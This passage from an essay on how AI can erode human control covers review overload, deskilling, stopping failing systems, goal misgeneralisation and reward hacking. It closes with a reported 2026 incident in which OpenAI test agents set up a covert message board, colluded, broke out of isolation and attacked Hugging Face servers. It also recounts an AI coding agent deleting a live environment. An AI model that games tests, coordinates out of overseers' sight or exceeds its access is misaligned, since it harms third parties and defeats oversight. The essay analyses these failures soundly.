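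The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer approached the target in the tenth month. By the end, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
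| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The queue formula may explain why the reviews got thinner. A reviewer who can clear ten cases a day and receives eight has a half-day turnaround. If arrivals double to 16, she must be able to clear 18 a day to keep that turnaround, which means spending 44% less time on each case. The company's reviewers seem to have adjusted in a similar way. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

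People at the company reviewed more changes in total than before because the volume had tripled. But the share of changes that no person reviewed rose from about 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold.

The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed flat, but this is weak evidence about code quality because the standard for merging had changed. Reverts, which undo merged changes, are better evidence, and their share fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. A slow decline is harder to rule out because these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. Human comments may also never have prevented many of the mistakes that lead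 to reverts, in which case the company lost little by having fewer comments.

Whether the company lost control depends on the goal. It gained control over how much software it could produce. If it also wanted a person to examine each change before release, it moved further from that goal, and it measured success by counting merged pull requests, which did not show this change. Conditions were also favourable, because the company set no limits on spending for AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most. A company with older code might benefit less, and its reviewers might find the changes harder to check.

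### Science, courts and volunteers

Scientific publishing has a similar imbalance. Chin and colleagues report that AI has enabled people to mass-produce low-quality papers, which overwhelm moderators. One of their examples is ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, whose organisers had to deal with the use of AI in both writing and reviewing papers.

Conferences find most of their reviewers among the people who submit papers. Suppose each researcher submits one paper and every paper needs four reviews, so each researcher has to write four. If AI lets everyone submit two papers, everyone has to write eight reviews. Reading a paper critically hasn't become twice as fast, so some reviewers will be tempted to hand the job to a chatbot. If they do, the conference can still meet its deadline, but some authors will get chatbot reviews presented as a person's work.

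arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, chose to cut demand. Chin and colleagues report that its computer science section now considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. In Ashby's terms this is a passive defence, like a tortoise's shell, which blocks a blow without finding out what it was. It's cheap and it works on papers of any kind. But it also delays good review articles, and it passes the checking on to journals and conferences that have the same problem.

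Courts have less freedom to refuse cases, so their ability to keep up depends a lot on how hard fakes are to check. A chatbot may invent a legal precedent, but a clerk can find out within minutes that it isn't in the official records. There is no complete record of genuine voice messages, so checking a disputed recording may require an expert.

Fakes also add work by casting doubt on real evidence. Suppose lawyers dispute ten of the 200 recordings a court hears each year. If convincing fakes become common enough that lawyers dispute 80, the court needs eight times as many examinations, even if every recording is genuine. Chin and colleagues don't count such disputes, so it isn't clear how many courts are close to that point.

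The people who maintain open-source software, which anyone can inspect and use, are often volunteers. Strangers send them reports of security flaws, and a chatbot can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Suppose a maintainer has time to investigate 20 reports a month. She used to receive 20, of which five were real, and she found all five. Now AI helps people send her 200, of which ten are real. If she can't tell them apart beforehand and picks 20 at random, she will find one real flaw a month on average instead of five, even though people are reporting twice as many.

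She could accept only reports with a working demonstration, such as a file that crashes the program. A computer can test each file and discard the reports whose files don't cause a crash. Some people who find real flaws won't be able to supply a demonstration, but she would probably miss fewer of those flaws this way than by picking reports at random.

### Faster than a patch or a law

Real reports cause trouble too if they arrive faster than anyone can fix the flaws. The average number of known but unfixed flaws equals the rate of discovery multiplied by the average time to fix one. If researchers find two flaws a week in a product and each takes four weeks to fix, about eight are open at any time. If AI raises the rate to ten a week, about 40 are open, and the developers would have to fix each flaw in less than six days on average to get back to eight. After they write a patch, the code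 that repairs a flaw, someone has to test it, and then every customer has to install it. Publishing the patch can also help attackers, who may be able to work out from the change where the flaw was and attack customers who haven't installed it yet.

In the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, only the last four of the 88 days before the portal went offline came after the agency's staff had found OpenAI's email. A faster warning would therefore have helped far more than a faster repair. But OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations, and each has to investigate its own incident. If many such warnings reached one agency in the same week, it could easily need more than a month to respond, instead of four days.

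Regulators work even more slowly. Chin and colleagues argue that AI has lengthened the lag between new technology and the rules for it. If a rule takes two years to write and developers replace their models every six months, then by the time it takes effect, the current models will be four generations newer than the ones its drafters studied. Even if the government kept to its schedule, Australia's AI safety bill would reach parliament more than six months after the Medicare breach.

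A broadly worded rule stays useful for longer than a narrow one. A duty to report any serious incident within three days would apply to systems that nobody has invented yet, so legislators would not need to write a new rule for each one. But regulators and judges would have to decide case by case what "serious" means, so they would take on part of the work that legislators save. Some delay in writing rules is also useful. A government that wrote rules within weeks of every new model would often regulate dangers that turned out to be minor, and companies would struggle to keep up.

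Another option is to slow the disturbance down. In the "flash crash" of 2010, ordinary trading algorithms, with no AI, reacted to each other so quickly that share prices briefly collapsed. People can't trade at that speed, but an exchange can halt trading to give them time to assess the situation. An online service can limit how many requests it accepts per minute. Slowing things down works best where a short wait does little harm to honest users, and it does little against an attacker who needs only one request.

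### Can AI help people keep up?

One objection is that people can also use AI to respond. Technology has mostly increased what people can deal with, and Chin and colleagues give examples involving AI. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, let medical researchers do analyses they couldn't do before, and generative AI lets people who can't program carry out programming tasks.

If AI speeds up producing work and reviewing it equally, each case is finished sooner. Suppose arrivals triple from eight to 24 cases a day and the reviewer's capacity triples from ten to 30. The average time per case, including waiting, then falls from half a day to a sixth of a day. But if her capacity only doubles, to 20, her backlog grows by four cases a day. Whether AI overloads reviewers therefore depends on whether it helps more with producing work or with checking it, which varies by type of work.

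AI is most likely to help people catch up with the demands it creates where a machine can check the result without using judgement. A program can look up a cited precedent or run a file that is supposed to cause a crash, and the answer doesn't depend on how persuasive the lawyer or the bug report was. Software could even end up safer, because a flaw that defenders fix stays fixed, while attackers have to keep finding new ones. This assumes that defenders find flaws first, customers install the patches, and AI-written code doesn't add flaws faster than AI-assisted reviewers remove them.

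Where checking does take judgement, people who use a defending AI have the new job of assessing its judgements. Suppose 100 cases a day now reach the reviewer who can clear ten. She has an AI settle most of them and pass her the six it finds hardest. She spends the equivalent of two cases a day auditing the AI's decisions, which leaves capacity for eight. She can therefore keep up with the hard cases and clears them, on average, half a day after they arrive, as she did before the caseload grew.

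She knows much less about the AI. It settles 94 cases a day and she audits two of them. If it gets 2% wrong, she finds a mistake about once every 25 working days. Suppose its error rate doubles, perhaps because forgers have learned what it misses. Over the next 50 working days, she would expect to find four mistakes instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce. In that time, the AI would make about 94 extra mistakes. She could audit more, but only by taking fewer hard cases or letting her queue grow.

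Software developers already disagree about how much human review code needs. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one camp sees human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains, while the other wants people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM leans strongly towards the first view. Its instructions to AI agents include the rule that code "must not be reviewed by humans". The second approach can tire reviewers, and the same paper warns that fatigue leads to shallow or skipped reviews. A tired reviewer who approves every change provides little oversight beyond formal approval.

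The flat revert rate that He and colleagues found gives the first camp some support, at least for routine changes. But rare and expensive mistakes would hardly affect an average, so a company can't use that rate to decide how to handle them. A defending AI with more freedom to handle unfamiliar cases also has more room to do something its owners don't want, and a company that has dismissed its reviewers can't quickly bring them back.

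He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A company might require a person to review every change to its payment system but let AI approve spelling corrections. This lets people focus their limited attention where mistakes would do the most harm. Someone also has to check how the changes are sorted, because a change that looks like a spelling correction can rename an account.

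## Can people still act when the AI fails or is switched off?

Suppose the delivery company has ten dispatchers, who plan 1,000 routes a day by hand. It buys an AI planner that finds better routes. Over the next few years, eight dispatchers leave and the company doesn't replace them. The other two answer complaints and hardly ever plan a route. Parcels arrive sooner and costs fall.

Then the planner breaks down. At their old speed, two dispatchers could plan 200 routes a day. If they are out of practice and work half as fast, they can plan 100, a tenth of what the company needs. They may manage even fewer if nobody has updated the depot's maps or the list of drivers' phone numbers since the company started using the planner. The company lost at least 90% of its capacity to work without AI while its delivery figures were improving.

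Part of this loss is deskilling, in which people lose a skill because a machine has been doing the task for them. The rest comes from having fewer people and neglecting procedures, so a company can lose its fallback even if nobody loses any skills.

### The ironies of automation

The argument is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, discussed industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by in case the computer failed. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, which often included emergencies.

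An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice by the time he has to take over. If a reading then looks odd, he may not know whether the plant is failing or he has misjudged his last correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

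The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge wrote that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Having people watch the machine doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to faults, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a chatbot that gives a fluent wrong answer doesn't.

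Bainbridge's final irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training. If a system fails every week, its operator gets about 50 chances a year to practise. If it fails once in five years, some operators will have no experience of handling a failure. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, and she reported a concern that the systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

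It isn't clear how well this applies to chatbots. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that researchers established the classic effects of automation by studying trained operators in narrow fields. Most chatbot users have no such training and ask about many subjects. They may have less skill to lose, but they may also never acquire the skills they use the chatbot for.

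### Taking the assistant away

The simplest way to look for such a loss is to give people an AI assistant, remove it, and compare them with people who never had it. Liu, Christian and colleagues did this in three randomised trials with a total of 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). About half the participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. The control group did every problem alone.

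| Trial | People analysed | Solved after losing the AI | Solved by the control group | Skipped (AI group / control group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably much too large. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. If everyone excluded had stayed in and failed all three final problems, both groups would have scored about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but these people had struggled with easier problems.

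In the second trial, Liu and colleagues fixed the flaw by testing everyone before the AI appeared. They then excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap shrank to six points. This is the best estimate for fractions, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

Ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so these trials probably measured effort and missed practice more than lost skill. The control group had just solved similar problems themselves. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by giving up. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more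 motivated to begin with.

The trials also can't show whether the effect lasts, because participants attempted the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI. *PAUSE* (2026) cites a longer study of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and did worse on later questions under supervision. The study wasn't an experiment, so other changes in those years may have contributed, but missed practice is a plausible cause.

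*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed people for a month to test whether talking to a chatbot taught them to recognise fake news. In each of three sessions, participants judged four headlines with pictures, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new headlines without its help. The chatbot raised accuracy on the headlines they discussed by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new headlines was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because participants missed more fakes.

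Participants' scores at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, suggest a milder problem. Their accuracy was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, a difference that could be due to chance. They seem to have recovered between sessions, so the larger fall may reflect tiredness or a temporary habit of leaving the work to the chatbot. Rani and colleagues could not rule out boredom with the study, because they had no group that did the same tasks without AI. They also analysed only 67 of their 105 recruits, mostly because others dropped out. Still, even a temporary lapse could matter to someone who goes straight from a chatbot to a social media feed.

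*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind, but its evidence is weaker. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas and had trouble quoting their own essays. In a final session, 18 people switched conditions, and those who went from ChatGPT to writing unaided still showed reduced connectivity in some measurements. The researchers called this effect "cognitive debt".

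Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in a comment on this preprint that such a study would need about 159 participants. They also found that the preprint contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the final session, and that it doesn't make clear how it corrected for chance findings across as many as 1,000 statistical tests. Lower connectivity may just mean that people were paying attention to different things. Someone who can't quote a text that a chatbot wrote for them hasn't necessarily become worse at writing.

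### Doctors who had the skill already

The students and paid volunteers in these experiments may never have been very good at the tasks. Evidence about experts comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced such a system (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). The study covered only colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did *without* AI, 795 in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

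If AI caused this, doctors found no adenoma in about six more patients in every 100, even though the doctors were experts. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods. Once a centre has AI, staff may use it for certain patients, which would change the mix of patients who have unassisted procedures. The season, or some other change at the centres, could also have affected the results.

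A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after the researchers removed it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, this group's rate after AI was not clearly different from its rate before, so they found no sign that the group had gained or lost skill.

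This trial wasn't randomised either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors may also have kept their skill because the AI wasn't helping them and they relied on it little. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because their margins of error overlap and a small decline among experts would fit both. Neither is enough to conclude that AI makes doctors worse in general. But the Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI, which a hospital could easily neglect once every procedure uses it.

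### Where will the next experts come from?

An experienced endoscopist who stops using AI can return to old habits, but a trainee who learned with AI may have none, a problem some medical educators call "never-skilling". AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality when they worked independently. The study compared only six endoscopists, so one gifted trainee could have changed the result.

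A larger threat to the supply of experts is that employers may stop hiring beginners. Suppose a firm has 40 experts, two of whom retire each year, and it takes five years to train a replacement. AI can now do the beginners' work, so the firm stops hiring them. For five years it still has 40 experts, because its existing trainees continue to qualify. In the eighth year the firm notices the shortage and starts hiring again, but the first new expert won't qualify until the thirteenth year, when the firm will be down to 24.

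In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to follow employment after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and found signs that employers are hiring fewer beginners. In the paper's first version, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The gap was larger in later versions. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

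Remote work might explain some of this. Jobs that AI can do are mostly done at a computer, so people can often do them from home, and beginners learn less when their colleagues aren't in the room. Employers might therefore have stopped hiring beginners even without AI. The Stanford researchers found a similar pattern in jobs that people can't easily do remotely, which suggests that remote work isn't the whole explanation. Higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 may also have played a part. The firm with 40 experts would face the same shortage whatever the cause, but a firm that blames AI for a problem caused by remote work will choose the wrong remedy.

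Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows how a firm can cut too many staff and recover. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. It had largely stopped hiring, and its workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

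This was a limited retreat, because Klarna kept its AI assistant. Not all of the earlier reduction was due to AI, either. Klarna could also reverse course fairly easily, because many people already have experience in customer service, new recruits can learn the job in weeks, and customers complain when service gets worse. A hospital that ran short of endoscopists would need years to train more, and patients wouldn't complain about missed adenomas because they wouldn't know about them.

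### Stopping a system and undoing what it did

People who notice that an AI system is failing still have to intervene. Chin and colleagues point out that an intervention can fail because nobody acts, or because someone acts at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Someone needs the authority to stop the system, enough time to limit the damage, and another way to do the work.

Suppose a warehouse's AI agent starts sending out 200 wrong orders an hour at night. The supervisor on duty notices at once but isn't allowed to switch it off, and it takes her three hours to reach a manager who is. By then the agent has sent 600 more wrong orders. If each one takes staff five minutes to cancel, they will spend 50 hours on work the supervisor could have prevented if she had been allowed to switch the agent off.

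If she has that authority, she may sometimes stop a system that is working well. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched it to manual, though running it by hand presumably kept them in practice. A sensible rule would let anyone on duty stop a system when doing so causes little disruption, and have them get a second opinion otherwise.

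Stopping an AI system does not reverse what it has already done, as an outage at Amazon illustrates. In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, was interrupted for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. By the time anyone could have stopped the agent, the service would already have been down, and restoring it would have taken longer than stopping the agent.

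Amazon disputed this account of the cause. It blamed user error, specifically access controls that gave an engineer broader permissions than intended. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 geographic regions. Afterwards, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

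The two accounts are compatible. The agent may have made a bad choice that it could carry out only because its permissions were loose, in which case tighter permissions would have prevented the outage. A person could have deleted the same environment, as Amazon says, but an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live service to fix a problem in it. Permissions that are safe enough for experienced staff may therefore be too broad for an agent. The outage is weak evidence about AI agents in general, because it is a single case and the most detailed information comes from a company that sells the agent.

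Whether a fallback has to work immediately depends on what happens when everything stops. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically if that is simple and cheap. An aircraft has to keep flying, so someone or something must stabilise it first. She thought pilots and operators could sometimes buy time with responses they had practised until they needed no thought. If a failure is too fast for people and no reliable automatic response exists, she wrote, nobody should build the process unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. By this reasoning, a company can safely let AI write its newsletter with no fallback because the newsletter can wait, but a hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients to see first needs staff who can take over within minutes.

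Rising expectations can also make a fallback inadequate. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical model, defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a task demands and what people can do unaided. The gap grows if people lose skill or if their employer raises its demands to match what they can do with AI. The engineers whose company told them to double their output could keep all their skills and still be unable to meet the new target without AI. Their managers could switch it off, but they would then miss the deadlines they had set since it arrived.

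Software teams may also lose track of how their product works. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes work by Storey, who uses "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its own system. If code that nobody has read breaks a payment system, the engineer on call has to work out during the outage what the code does. She could ask an AI to explain it, unless the AI has failed too.

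### What about calculators?

One objection is that people have always given up skills to tools. Hardly anyone can calculate a square root by hand, and this does no harm because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. If AI becomes as dependable, it may be worth losing some older skills to use it.

Suppose a team gets 80% of cases right without AI and 90% with it, but after years of relying on AI, the team gets only 60% right when the AI is unavailable. On average, the team still gets more cases right by using AI as long as the AI is available more than two thirds of the time. If it is available 99% of the time, the gain in correct cases while it works is about 50 times the loss while it is down.

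However, the average doesn't account for how harmful each mistake is or how many organisations an outage affects at once. A mistake during an outage may do far more harm than an ordinary one, for example if a cyberattack disables a hospital's AI while the hospital is also diverting ambulances. With the numbers above, the trade-off stops being worthwhile if mistakes during outages are about 50 times as harmful. Organisations that depend on the same supplier may also lose their AI at the same time, so they can't borrow staff from each other.

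The other problem is that AI can be available but wrong. To notice its errors, people often need the skill it has replaced. Similarly, someone who enters a wrong number into a calculator can often catch the mistake with a rough estimate, but only if they know some arithmetic. In the earlier example of joint accuracy, a person corrected 30% of an AI's wrong answers. If deskilling reduces that to 10%, and the AI is right 90% of the time, the pair's accuracy falls from about 91% to about 89%. A manager would hardly notice this drop, but the person now misses 90% of the AI's mistakes instead of 70%.

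Liu and colleagues add that some skills are needed for learning others. An adult who has forgotten how to add fractions can use a calculator, but a child who never learns may struggle with algebra. This is a strong argument for teaching fractions, but it doesn't show that every skill deserves the same protection, because some, such as navigating by the stars, are rarely needed to learn others, such as driving.

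Losing a skill is harmless when the tool that replaces it works almost whenever people need it, when they can recognise the tool's errors without the skill, and when they don't need the skill to learn something else that matters. If a failure would be serious, enough people also have to keep the skill for everyone else to rely on them. Spelling meets these conditions for most adults, but diagnosis doesn't yet, because a doctor who can't diagnose is unlikely to recognise a wrong diagnosis. If AI becomes so accurate that doctors' corrections do more harm than good, preserving their skill for everyday checking will make less sense, although hospitals will still need it for outages.

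### How to use AI without losing the skill

Some ways of using AI seem to preserve more skill than others. Randazzo and colleagues (2025) watched more than 200 Boston Consulting Group consultants use AI on the same business problem. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises their findings.

| Group | Share of consultants | How they used AI | Skills they built |
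|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Worked with it throughout, questioning and revising its output | Use of AI, while keeping their own expertise |
| Centaurs | 14% | Did the main analysis themselves and asked for specific help | Their own expertise |
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed over the whole problem in one or two prompts | Neither |

One centaur, for instance, asked the AI for the formula for a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. Centaurs made the most accurate recommendations. Among the self-automators, 44% submitted the AI's output unchanged.

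This result is not enough to recommend that everyone work like a centaur. The consultants chose their own methods, so centaurs may have been more accurate because they were better consultants to begin with. A single task is also too short to show lasting changes in expertise. The result does agree with the second fraction trial, in which people who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as people who had no AI. To find out whether the method makes the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign people to each method and test them without AI months later.

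The way an AI responds may also affect how much people learn. In the experiment on fake news, participants whose chatbot asked them guiding questions tended to do worse while using it and better on new items afterwards. This was only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people learn more when they have to do some of the work. Companies may be slow to sell such a chatbot because users would see the lower scores first. Katherine Kellogg, one of the researchers on the consultant study, told MIT Sloan that companies should set up training and workflows so that people, especially novices, can improve their skills while they use AI.

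To maintain skills that people already have, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. The delivery company could have its two dispatchers plan one depot's routes by hand every Friday. This would keep them in practice, and the managers would learn how many routes the dispatchers could plan in an emergency and which phone numbers were out of date.

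Practising without AI has a bigger downside in medicine. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about 40% of procedures with AI and 32% before they had it. If a hospital made them work without AI one day a week, some patients that day would probably leave with polyps that AI would have helped to find. The doctors could instead practise on recorded procedures and mark what they see before the AI's markings appear. Recordings wouldn't train them to handle the camera, but AI hasn't taken over that part of the job.

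## What happens when AI agents pursue the wrong goals?

The driver who stole the delivery company's truck had good information, working equipment and skill, but he used them for his own purposes. An AI agent can cause its user to lose control in a similar way while it is still trying to finish the job the user gave it.

### How an agent's goal can differ from its user's

Suppose the delivery company tells an AI agent to reduce the share of parcels that arrive late. The agent could do this by promising every customer a date two weeks later than before. The fault lies in the objective, because the managers wanted faster deliveries but chose a measure that also improves when the company promises later dates.

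Even with a sound objective, the agent may learn a different goal. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and different goals can produce behaviour that scores equally well in training. An agent meant to find the quickest route may learn to prefer the shortest one if it practised only in a flat city, where the two were nearly always the same. Developers may not notice until it sends trucks over a mountain pass when a longer road would be quicker. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

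In reward hacking, a model scores well without doing the task. For example, the agent might mark parcels as delivered when the truck turns into the street. This improves only the records, whereas promising later delivery dates did reduce the number of parcels that arrived after the promised date.

An agent can also pursue the right goal in ways nobody authorised. It might find a password for the city's traffic lights and turn them green for the company's trucks. The parcels would arrive on time, as the managers wanted, but the city would have lost control of its junctions. Measuring the time from order to delivery would stop the agent from promising later delivery dates, but not from changing the traffic lights. To prevent that, the company has to limit which systems the agent can access or train it to respect limits.

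### The best of 100 candidates

Developers usually can't measure what they want directly, so they select models and behaviour with a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a test score. Suppose a developer has many candidate versions of an agent. Each has a true value *V* and receives a score

*S* = *V* + *E*

where *E* is measurement error. *V* and *E* are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

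The developer tests 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

average of *V* when *S* is *s* = *s* / 2

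The winner's true value therefore averages only about 1.8. The other half of its score is error, because the developer selected for overrated candidates as well as good ones.

| Candidates tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | True value if 1 in 100 candidates cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

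Testing more candidates widens the gap between score and true value, because half of every extra point of score is error. The developer still gains, as the third column shows, but by less than the scores rise. Better measurement would help more. If the error's standard deviation fell by half, the best of 100 candidates would score about 2.8 and have a true value of about 2.2.

In the last column, cheating causes much larger errors. On average, one candidate in 100 has found a way to cheat that gives it a score of 10 and a true value of 0. The chance that at least one candidate cheats is about 10% among ten candidates, 63% among 100, and close to 100% among 1,000. Beyond a certain point, testing more candidates makes the winner worse, even though its score keeps rising.

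A more capable model can think of more ways to do a task, but it may also think of more ways to cheat, so a test that was good enough for its predecessor may not be good enough for it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, could attack software. It had trained the research model to be highly persistent and did not intend to release it. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to use that flaw to capture a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

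Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and how some discovered that they could leave each other messages in a service that supplied them with software. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used this message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

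The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

The agents got into Hugging Face with login details that people had left exposed online and exploited weaknesses in its systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents had also broken into OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day.

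It had missed earlier chances to stop them. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking the ExploitGym test, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the software service. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet realise that the agents had been working together.

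### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task without using the intended flaw. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would check their records and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI used no such scorer. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the supposed check worked.

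The investigators had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an approved tool and thinks this habit carried over to the message board. If so, the cooperation was a case of goal misgeneralisation. Chin and colleagues distinguish vertical alignment, between a subsystem and the larger system it serves, from horizontal alignment, between subsystems. These agents had strong horizontal alignment but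 too little vertical alignment.

Many of the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A few held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

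OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored and copied it, and training rewarded it for the result. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. That combination may well be rare, but by OpenAI's account, training had rewarded the habits that made it dangerous.

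### What the investigators could not establish

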